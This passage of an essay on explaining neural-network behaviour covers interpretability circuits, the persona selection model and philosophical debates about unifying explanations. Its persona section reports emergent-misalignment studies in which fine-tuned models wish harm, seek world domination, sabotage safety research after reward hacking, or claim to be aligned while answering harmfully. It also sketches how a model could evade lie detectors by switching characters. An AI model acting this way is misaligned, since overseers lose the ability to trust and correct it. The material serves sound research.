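The model adds largely with 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. They fall into clusters, one for each size of circle, and the model uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

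For this model, the evidence favours a general adding device over a collection of unrelated rules. Whether to call it one mechanism depends on the level of description, because each cluster solves its own small problem in parallel with the others. Goodfire's own summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. When they tried to change the answer by moving the model's position on the circles, they had to push about ten times harder than normal.

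Even if a model used a single mechanism for addition, that mechanism would not explain all of its arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons matter only for that operation. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models generally use simple rules alongside more general mechanisms. If so, researchers should ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task before they ask what kind of system it is.

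### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model given "cold, hot; tall, short; fast" will usually continue with "slow". It learns the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that components called *induction heads* account for most in-context learning. An induction head is a kind of attention head, the component that makes attention links. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. If "Niko Tinbergen" has appeared once, an induction head will predict "Tinbergen" the next time "Niko" appears.

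Their evidence was good for small models, where removing induction heads damaged in-context learning. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the heads appeared during training at about the point when the models suddenly became better at using context. Kantamneni and Tegmark later cited the result without qualification. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes a debate about how directly induction heads are involved.

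An induction head that only copies words could not supply "slow", because the word appears nowhere in the example. Other researchers had found heads that carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". They called the summary a *function vector*, because copying it into a run without examples makes the model perform the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head by removing them. Some heads score highly as both, so removing all the induction heads also removes some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also tested removing only the heads of each kind that did not rank highly as the other. Accuracy on tasks set by examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models.

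The two groups measured "in-context learning" somewhat differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts words late in a long text than words near its beginning, whereas Yin and Steinhardt focused mainly on accuracy on tasks like the one with opposites. Both are reasonable meanings of the term, and induction heads may well matter more for predicting long texts, which repeat many names and phrases. The Thayers and their critics also used "mimicry" in different senses.

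Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. In Tinbergen's terms, induction heads may therefore help explain how a model develops the ability, even where they do not explain well how the finished model uses it.

### Six neurons for the word "an"

Some behaviours depend on a very small part of a network. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues published *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, in which they searched Llama-3.1-8B for such behaviours without choosing the tasks in advance. They recorded which neurons mattered most for each of ten million prompts and grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered together. They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts.

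A group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model continues with "essential", but without the six neurons its first choice is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The model gave its first choice an average probability of 57% on these prompts. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by an average of 42 percentage points, while removing six random neurons usually made little difference. When the researchers instead removed nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only the six and four others that are active for most text, the probability changed by only 8 points.

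This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because it shows that the group is necessary as well as sufficient, at least within those layers. But removing any one of its six members has almost no effect, and one pair does nearly as well as all six together. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, is less redundant, and removing one neuron is enough to spoil the result.

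Such groups cover a modest share of what the model does. For 10.3% of the test prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that could stand in for all the neurons in at least one layer. Random groups did so for 3%. A single group accounted for twelve or more of the model's 32 layers in only 3.3% of prompts. Most of the groups handle small matters such as stock phrases or the suppression of a particular word. Fewer than 4% handle retrieval or computation, including arithmetic. The true coverage could be higher, because the search examined only the last position in each prompt and could miss groups that work across several positions.

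### From one model to the next

Both the 28 neurons for addition and the six for "an" come from Llama-3.1-8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists in other models. A component's position is an especially poor guide, because attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Trott distinguishes several ways in which two models can share a mechanism. Their components may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, or connect to other components in the same way. Two models can match in only some of these respects.

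Trott checked this with attention heads that look at the preceding word, in four sizes of Pythia model. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly a thousand training steps, or about two billion word fragments, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their positions varied considerably more, particularly between sizes. The study measured where the heads look, which doesn't prove what they do.

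*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a version of GPT-2, trained further on arithmetic, that also added numbers by combining a rough estimate with exact remainders. Its attention layers did most of the remainder computation, whereas in Llama the 28 neurons do much of it. Many models may share this general strategy even though different parts carry it out.

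Readers can judge how widely a claim about a circuit applies only if the researchers state which prompts they sampled, which baselines they used, which alternatives they tried and which models they covered. The researchers should also report the prompts they discarded, such as those that the model got wrong or that the method could not explain. Their baselines should include as many random components as the circuit contains and, if the method might find structure in anything, a network with random weights. They should try at least once to find a different circuit that does equally well. The table gives these details for the two groups of neurons in Llama.

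| What to state | 28 neurons for addition | Six neurons for "an" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | Sums of two numbers from 1 to 100; questions about months, weekdays and hours; no subtraction | 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text |
| Baselines | The average neuron in the same layer, for how closely its output lines up with the circles | Six random neurons in place of the group |
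| Alternatives tried | Moving round a circle of months, weekdays or hours | Every smaller combination of the six neurons |
| Models covered | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |

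## A worked case: explaining AI assistants as characters the model plays

One explanation of chatbot behaviour treats the assistant as a character, or *persona*, that the language model plays. It covers a chatbot's manner, its preferences and some of its misbehaviour, so it is much broader than the explanation based on the six neurons that pick the word after "an". Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, named this account and stated it most fully in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They credit the idea to others who had discussed it since 2022.

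### From many characters to one

To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want. Marks and colleagues give the example of Linda, who asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. A sensible continuation depends on what David would do. A model learns to imitate many characters, including fictional robots, by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then format each chat as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and train the model further on the Assistant's lines. According to Marks and colleagues, this training refines the model's picture of the Assistant, and the model still plays a character afterwards.

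They describe the refinement as a weighing of evidence. Each training example consists of a request, *x*, and a reply, *y*, and the model in effect asks what sort of character, *c*, would reply that way:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

A character's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that it would have given the reply. Suppose the replies are programs with unrequested security holes, and only three characters are possible.

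| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing such a program | After one program | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98.9% | 1% | 73% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 22% | 1% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 60% | 4% | 99% |

With these invented numbers, ten programs make malice almost certain, even though carelessness was ten times as likely at the start. Malicious people also do harm in other ways, so the account predicts that the model will misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat later training as only this kind of updating. Taken literally, the formula implies that a few thousand examples would make a model malicious in practically every reply, which does not happen.

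The main claim is stronger in the post than in Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers. According to the post, the persona "largely" governs the assistant's behaviour, while the summary calls it "an important part" of that behaviour. "Largely" suggests more than half, but a cause could be an important part of behaviour while accounting for a fifth of it. The record for this claim uses the stronger wording and follows the form used earlier for Thayer's.

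| Date | Claim | Scope | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (earlier versions from 2022) | An assistant's behaviour is largely that of a character the model learned to simulate from text and later training refined | Current AI assistants talking with users; possibly less true as later training grows | Lapses out of character; clumsy acting by a model of limited ability; perhaps goals that belong to no character |

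*The persona selection model*, a copy of the post on a discussion forum, also states that the account does not claim that the persona explains everything, or that the Assistant is a single, consistent character in every context. Marks and colleagues call the account's completeness an open question and say they are unsure of the answer. Thayer dropped his exceptions over the years, but Marks and colleagues have kept these qualifications, so critics of the account have to address claims that ignore them.

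### Bad code and a toxic character

The best-known evidence is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.) Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their two controls, in which the effect did not appear. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code presented as teaching material.

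In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance caused more misbehaviour than bad code. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out the thousand whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then *steered* the model with each one, adding the feature's pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it, and kept the ten features that controlled the misbehaviour best.

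The strongest of the ten features responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. When Wang and colleagues added this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the fine-tuned models, those models misbehaved less. The feature's activity also rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any well-behaved one. These results fit the persona account well, since the feature came from text about characters and fine-tuning on bad advice made it more active.

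Wang and colleagues chose the ten best features from a thousand, so their result needs a baseline. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which repeated the work on four open-weight models. After fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security answers, 17% to 35% of the models' replies to general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good answers.

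They picked about thirty features per model, mainly by reading descriptions of them, before testing what the features did. In the three models for which they report a baseline, steering with these features produced misaligned replies 2% to 5% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same pool. Only a fifth of the chosen features caused any misalignment, but some had large effects. Steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning had.

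Adding a feature can show that it is enough to cause misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning causes misbehaviour through that feature. Vetter and colleagues could also make misaligned models behave better by strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened, such as those for refusing requests and for being an assistant. In two of the models, the features that best caused misbehaviour did not reliably correct it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which supports the persona account, reports that steering against a trait at one layer does not always stop a model from acquiring it. Fine-tuning may therefore cause misbehaviour as much by weakening the helpful assistant character as by strengthening a villainous one.

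Some of the other evidence involves no malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied ordinary assistants and had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to jester. Marks and colleagues report that the models' internal representation of the Assistant was close to those of helpful professionals. The direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other roles was already present before assistant training.

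### What the account rules out

Some of these results could have gone against the account. The bird names might have had no effect on answers about other subjects, and the model's internal representation of the Assistant might have been unlike that of any character. Marks and colleagues also accept that behaviour very different from how any person, robot or fictional character behaves would count against the account.

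Marks and colleagues then discuss behaviour of that kind and explain it in other ways. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to play the Assistant and doing it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This could be right, but like Thayer's critical moment, it can explain away any awkward case unless there is independent evidence for it. One could test it by having the same model play other characters. If the model lacks the ability to answer correctly, it should fail in every role, but if it succeeds as a mathematics teacher, something other than inability must explain its failure as the Assistant.

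When an explanation has many characters available, its supporters can also switch to a different one whenever a prediction fails. A commenter on the forum copy of the post objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well. If the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless, the commenter argued, people would have called that a success for the persona account too. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file, though nobody asked for that. The commenter still disagreed, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

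The formula shows why argument could not settle this. If careless programmers write such code 60% of the time and malicious ones 30%, the probability of malice after ten examples is about 0.01%, a tenth of what it was before training. The account can therefore predict either more malice or less, depending on numbers nobody had measured in advance. Researchers could measure them by showing the training examples to a model without assistant training and asking it to describe who wrote them. They could then predict how each set of examples would change an assistant before fine-tuning it.

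In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

| Fine-tuned on | Questions that drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the description of a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
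| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% of the time |
| Insecure code | 65% | Never |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Never |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Never |

The versions in the top row act like villains and describe themselves that way, while the other three do harm but describe themselves as good. When asked which of two answers it was more likely to give, the insecure-code version picked its own harmful answers only 14% of the time and its own harmless ones 97% of the time.

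Someone could say that these three versions are playing a villain who lies about being one. But an account that allows both open and secret villains fits every result this experiment could have given, so the experiment cannot support it. It would be useful to check whether features for deception become active when these versions describe themselves as aligned. They should if the character is lying, but not if harmful answers and self-descriptions are separate habits.

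Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. Their result therefore does not refute Marks and colleagues' claim, but it counts against the popular version, in which bad training data switch on one evil character.

### Other explanations and the tests between them

At least five other explanations predict some of the same misbehaviour.

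| Rival explanation | A test that separates it from the persona account | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a habit, and the habit spreads | Train on the same bad replies, but have the user ask for them | Yes |
| Fine-tuning wears away safety training | Fine-tune a model that never had safety training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play characters at all | Ask the model to play many other characters | Yes |
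| The model learns narrow associations between situations and replies | Teach it a quirk that belongs to no familiar character | Yes |
| Some process outside any character steers the replies | Look for signs of lying inside a model that hides what it knows by switching characters | Proposed only |

The persona account explains one result better than the simplest version of the habit explanation does. When users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned, even though it has practised writing the same kind of code. The persona account easily explains this, because someone who writes bad code on request is merely obliging. However, the model might have learned a habit that depends on the request, such as "write bad code when asked". That habit wouldn't affect other conversations either, so the test doesn't rule it out.

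Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with rewards instead of examples. Models rewarded for wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and some referred in their written reasoning to a "bad boy persona". A model rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks became more deceptive but scored zero on the main misalignment test. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The persona account has to explain why learning to cheat led to a broadly malicious persona in one case and only a deceptive one in the other.

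Losing safety training is not enough to explain the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, and the one that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning on bad data also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They fine-tuned four models on secure and insecure code and had GPT-4o, one of the four, score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence.

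| Model | Alignment before | Alignment after secure code | Alignment after insecure code | Coherence after secure code | Coherence after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 | 96 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 | 77 | 43 |

All four had scored above 96 for coherence before fine-tuning. In the two GPT models, only insecure code did much harm, which replicates the original finding. In Qwen3, secure code reduced coherence as much as insecure code did, so part of that model's decline was not caused by bad content.

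Costa and Vicente then had each model play a hundred characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. If fine-tuning had only replaced the Assistant with a villain, the model's ratings as the tour guide should have stayed much the same.

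The fine-tuned models also did not closely resemble villains. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, but most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code still rated both highly when they were not playing anyone. The evidence of damage from inside the models is weaker. In the last layer of Qwen3, the characters differed from one another in fewer ways after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code, but the difference averaged over all 94 layers was tiny. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards a villain and lose some of its ability to play characters.

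*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the most direct test of narrow associations. Researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people. In one set, helpful characters began talking about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After this training, the Assistant talked about bees in roughly 50% of ordinary chats containing such an instruction, and about crows in roughly 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, it talked about crows more often than bees.

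This result supports the persona account's claim that resemblance matters, since the Assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it. But it conflicts with the account's other claim, that the model selects a character from those it already knows, because no familiar type of person responds to instructions with facts about bees. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the model learns what follows a certain internal state and repeats it whenever it reaches a similar state.

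However, the association must be fairly abstract. In another experiment, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language showed they disliked the work. The fine-tuned Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. A defender of the persona account could reply that a web page about a villain is not evidence about the Assistant. The defender would then need to state in advance which texts count as evidence, because stories about other people did change the Assistant in *Story Imprinting*.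 Format may explain part of the difference, because most of the *Story Imprinting* models learned the stories as replies that the Assistant had written for a user.

Marks and colleagues themselves give the best evidence that something may operate outside the Assistant. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a *user's* message about a coin flip. Heads meant Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the experiment, the model without assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

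The Assistant was not speaking, yet its preferences affected the result. Perhaps the model has preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or the model has learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. All three explanations predict more heads, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that the experiment shows which is right.

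They also describe how a model could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose the model can play Alice, who knows about the 2024 Olympics, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of those Olympics, it could switch to Bob whenever they come up. Bob's denial would be honest, so a detector built to recognise a lying character might miss the deception. A commenter proposed training such a detector on ordinary lies and testing it on a model that switches characters.

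### How much the account covers

The evidence supports some versions of the persona account much better than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Features tied to characters can change how an assistant behaves | Good. Steering worked in GPT-4o and four open models, with random features as a baseline in three of them |
| Fine-tuning on bad data misaligns models through such features | Partial. Steering against them often helps, but so does restoring features of the helpful assistant |
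| One malicious character explains emergent misalignment | Poor. Different data produce different misbehaviour and different self-descriptions |
| A character accounts for most of what an assistant ordinarily does | Unknown. None of these studies measured it |

Even in emergent misalignment, where the account has been most successful, the bad character usually appears in a minority of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports advice, 27% to 35% of replies to prompts on other subjects were misaligned. This is consistent with the persona account, in which training changes the odds of many possible Assistants, but a prediction that the bad character will appear every time would be wrong for most replies.

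Misalignment rates are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data, found that the rates depend on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that models with similar rates could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had seen the same variety in GPT-4o, where no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. The toxic persona feature, for example, made the model recommend crimes more often but did not increase its factual errors.

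Some of the effect may not need bad data. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour. An earlier study found 4.0% after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. When the rate is this low, a researcher can't assume that the model has inferred a malicious author, because unusual but harmless data may produce as much misalignment. Harmless data are less likely to explain the rates of 17% to 35% that Vetter and colleagues found, since their fine-tuning on good answers produced almost no misalignment.

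Wang and colleagues could almost eliminate the misbehaviour with about 120 examples of secure code, which looks like a quick switch back to the good character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery that depended largely on the length of the training replies. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Researchers should control for reply length before treating a fast recovery as evidence for a change of character.

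The type of model also matters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. If bad code is evidence of a bad character, the account has to explain why it didn't have this effect on the general versions. Weckauff and colleagues did get harmful answers from a general version of Qwen 2.5 after training it on insecure code, but they used different questions and counted the worst of ten answers.

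Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of a model's features were new after assistant training, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary behaviour characters explain. Most features concern things like grammar, facts and computer code. Knowing the Assistant's personality wouldn't explain how a model adds 36 and 59, for example. A model could also use old features in new ways. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from the original training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

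The Assistant may also differ in kind from the other characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it chats normally, plays a role or writes a story. The model kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant in all four roles studied, but not when it wrote characters in stories. A chatbot playing a pirate may therefore be more like the Assistant pretending to be a pirate than like a pirate in a novel, which complicates the view that the Assistant is just one of many characters the model plays.

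People outside Anthropic already rely on the account for larger purposes. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum essay, recommends it as one of the most important concepts for understanding the psychology of language models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses it to ask what in a language model could count as a mind, and defines personas as stable profiles that one can recognise again. The models that do harm while describing themselves as good are a problem for the second use, because their conduct and self-descriptions suggest different profiles.

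The completeness of the account also matters for safety. Marks and colleagues write that if it were complete, giving the Assistant character safe intentions would be enough to align an AI assistant. They expect that heavier training after the first stage could make models less like characters, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025. Testing the account on successive versions of a model during this training would show whether its predictions get worse. A developer who asked Weckauff's six models to describe themselves would have judged three of them safe, including the one that gave harmful answers to the most questions.

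## When one principle is enough, and where the comparison with camouflage breaks down

Despite Thayer's example, a broad explanation can be right. Newton explained the orbits of the planets and the fall of a stone with the same laws, and Maxwell brought light, electricity and magnetism under one theory. Some philosophers think that to explain facts is to connect them in this way.

### Many conclusions from few patterns

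In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), Philip Kitcher argued that scientists explain the world by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, such as "animal groups X and Y share trait T because both inherited it from a common ancestor and nothing has changed it since." A biologist can fill in the blanks with many groups and traits, so one pattern explains many facts.

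His example of births shows the appeal of this view. Over a century, a city's hospitals record about 104 boys for every 100 girls. Natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of each sex at the age of reproduction, and more boys than girls die before then. If boys are about 4% less likely to reach that age, 104 of them balance 100 girls. This explanation is more useful than a complete causal history of the ratio, which would cover every conception and pregnancy and teach us little. The same argument works for other cities.

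Thayer's theory does better than Cott's if we only count patterns, since Thayer had one main principle and Cott about ten. But Kitcher also wanted patterns to be stringent, meaning hard to satisfy, because a pattern that fits every case does not unify them. Although countershading is stringent, Thayer's 1909 theory was not. Gould quotes a complaint by Barbour and Phillips that Thayer counted an animal as protected if it resembled its surroundings, contrasted with them, or fell somewhere in between. Kitcher gave no general rule for trading the number of patterns against their stringency, so we can't use his account to work out how many strict patterns are worth one loose one.

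Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, showed how easily a pattern can seem to unify things. His example puts "God willed that" before each premise of every scientific explanation and adds the premise that whatever God wills happens. The explanations then share a form, but each explains exactly what it did before. Kitcher had responded to worries about over-eager unifiers by saying that scientists would recognise when no single pattern truly covered all the cases. Roland answers that Kitcher's criteria give scientists no grounds for rejecting the version with God, because it covers the same facts with the same number of equally strict patterns.

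"The colour hides the animal at the critical moment" works in much the same way if nobody has to identify the moment. So does "the model is playing a character who would do that" if nobody has to name the character beforehand. A quick check is to delete the added phrase and see whether any prediction disappears. Roland argues that Kitcher cannot use this check, because on Kitcher's view scientists must choose their patterns before they can tell which parts contribute anything, but anyone who doesn't share that view can still use it.

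The main rival view is that explaining something means tracing its causes. *Explanation and determination* (2011), a Leiden thesis, has a chapter arguing that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. Kitcher himself reports that the philosopher David Lewis asked what happens if the world isn't unified. If animal colour does have a mixture of causes, someone who prefers unity will choose a tidy explanation over the true one.

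Too much suspicion of unifying explanations can also lead people to reject a correct one. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift connected facts about rocks, fossils and ancient climates. Kitcher recounts that geologists in the 1920s and 1930s rejected it because they thought they knew that continents could not move. They were wrong, and the connections Wegener drew were already good evidence for his theory. Darwin had persuaded more of his contemporaries, partly because he answered the standard objections to his theory, such as the gaps in the fossil record.

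### The benefit of the doubt

Francis Allen made a practical case for general laws in 1912. If Thayer's conclusions were reasonable in the great majority of cases, Allen thought it only fair to give him the benefit of the doubt where proof was difficult or impossible. He argued that biologists had accepted evolution without explaining the origin of every species, so they could not demand that Thayer explain the colouring of every bird.

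Whether this is fair depends on why the remaining cases are doubtful. Suppose a biologist has studied 90 of the 100 bird species in a region and found that colour conceals 81 of them. If the other ten live on remote islands nobody has visited, a 90% chance that colour conceals each one is a reasonable first guess. If they are the ten brightest species, and the biologist left them until last because nobody could see how their colours would hide them, the biologist can infer little about them from the first 90. Most of Thayer's hard cases were like these bright species.

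Allen saw a further weakness in his own argument. The theory of evolution is universal by its nature, he wrote, whereas for coloration there may be several theories "which are not mutually exclusive". He saw no good reason to expect a universal law of colour before looking at the facts. He also suggested how the theories might be combined. Sexual selection could produce bright colours quickly, and natural selection could then limit them to those that also concealed. A deer's raised white tail might be invisible against the sky to a crouching panther but easily visible against foliage to the deer behind, whose eyes are higher. Allen still suspected that concealing coloration was close to universal, but his suggestions would let a biologist accept Thayer's optical account of concealment without denying that colour has other functions.

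For a species that nobody has studied, it is safer to assume that natural selection applies than that Thayer's theory does. Natural selection needs only inherited differences that affect how many offspring an animal leaves, and biologists have good reason to expect these even in unstudied species. Concealment also needs a predator or prey that relies on sight, and a background that the animal matches when that predator or prey could see it.

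In 1912 natural selection was still in dispute. Roosevelt thought that concealing colours came mostly from the direct effect of physical surroundings on every individual of a species. Allen found this vague because it did not explain how the surroundings produced the change. Thayer, not Roosevelt, was right on the more general question of natural selection.

Gould ends his essay with this contrast between levels of explanation. Thayer wanted to reduce a disorderly world to one beautiful principle, but animal colours serve several purposes. Gould thinks unifying principles exist at a deeper, more abstract level, and he gives evolution as an example. Selection can explain why a grouse is brown, a skunk striped and a peacock blue, but it is too general to show which function each colour serves.

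### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can test Gould's point on small neural networks because they can examine every part of them. A common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a small transformer that was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and eventually answered all the others correctly, so it had not merely memorised answers.

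In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network used the Clock, the method of adding angles that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Later that year *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second method. A network using the Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which lies inside the circle, and doubles that point's angle from the centre. The table applies both methods to a twelve-hour dial, where each hour is 30°.

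| Sum | Clock: total of the two angles | Pizza: direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre (the rim is 1) | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 390°, the same as 30°, so 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 30°, so 1 |
| 8 + 5 | 390°, the same as 30°, so 1 | 195° | 0.71 | 390°, so 1 |
| 1 + 7 | 240°, so 8 | None | 0 | No answer |

The last row shows the weakness of the Pizza method. Numbers on opposite sides of the dial have their halfway point at the centre, which has no direction. The formulas for the score that a network gives each possible answer, *c*, show the same thing. Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

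Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the halfway point's distance from the centre. This distance is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite, so the right answer's score stands out less. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

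Zhong and colleagues tested this on networks that added numbers from 0 to 58. In a network with fixed attention, they isolated single circles and found that the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three. With a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza method predicts. A network with ordinary attention did not show this pattern. Changing the strength of the attention or the width of the network could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used neither.

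Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by trying every input, but did not work out how the neurons performed it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) took up that question. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, in simpler two-layer networks, many neurons with noisy and biased signals can together pick out the right answer.

### Two algorithms or one

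McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two forms of one abstract method, which they compare to a theorem about remainders. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

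In their account, a network does something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons uses one circle and favours a set of answers close together on it. Only the right answer is in every group's set. This works even when the total is a prime number such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors.

By McCracken and colleagues' formula, with 59 numbers, five circles chosen at random give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's score beats every wrong answer's by a tenth of the maximum. With 5,900 numbers, nine circles are enough for the same chance. The number of circles also grew slowly in this way in networks of several designs.

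That prediction matters because the theory's central definition is loose. It counts any unbroken stretch of the circle, however long, as a set of answers that lie "close together", so finding such a set is weak evidence for the theory. McCracken and colleagues also predicted that each first-layer neuron would respond to the two numbers in simple waves. When they replaced neurons with such waves, the networks usually stayed accurate, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a second kind of wave.

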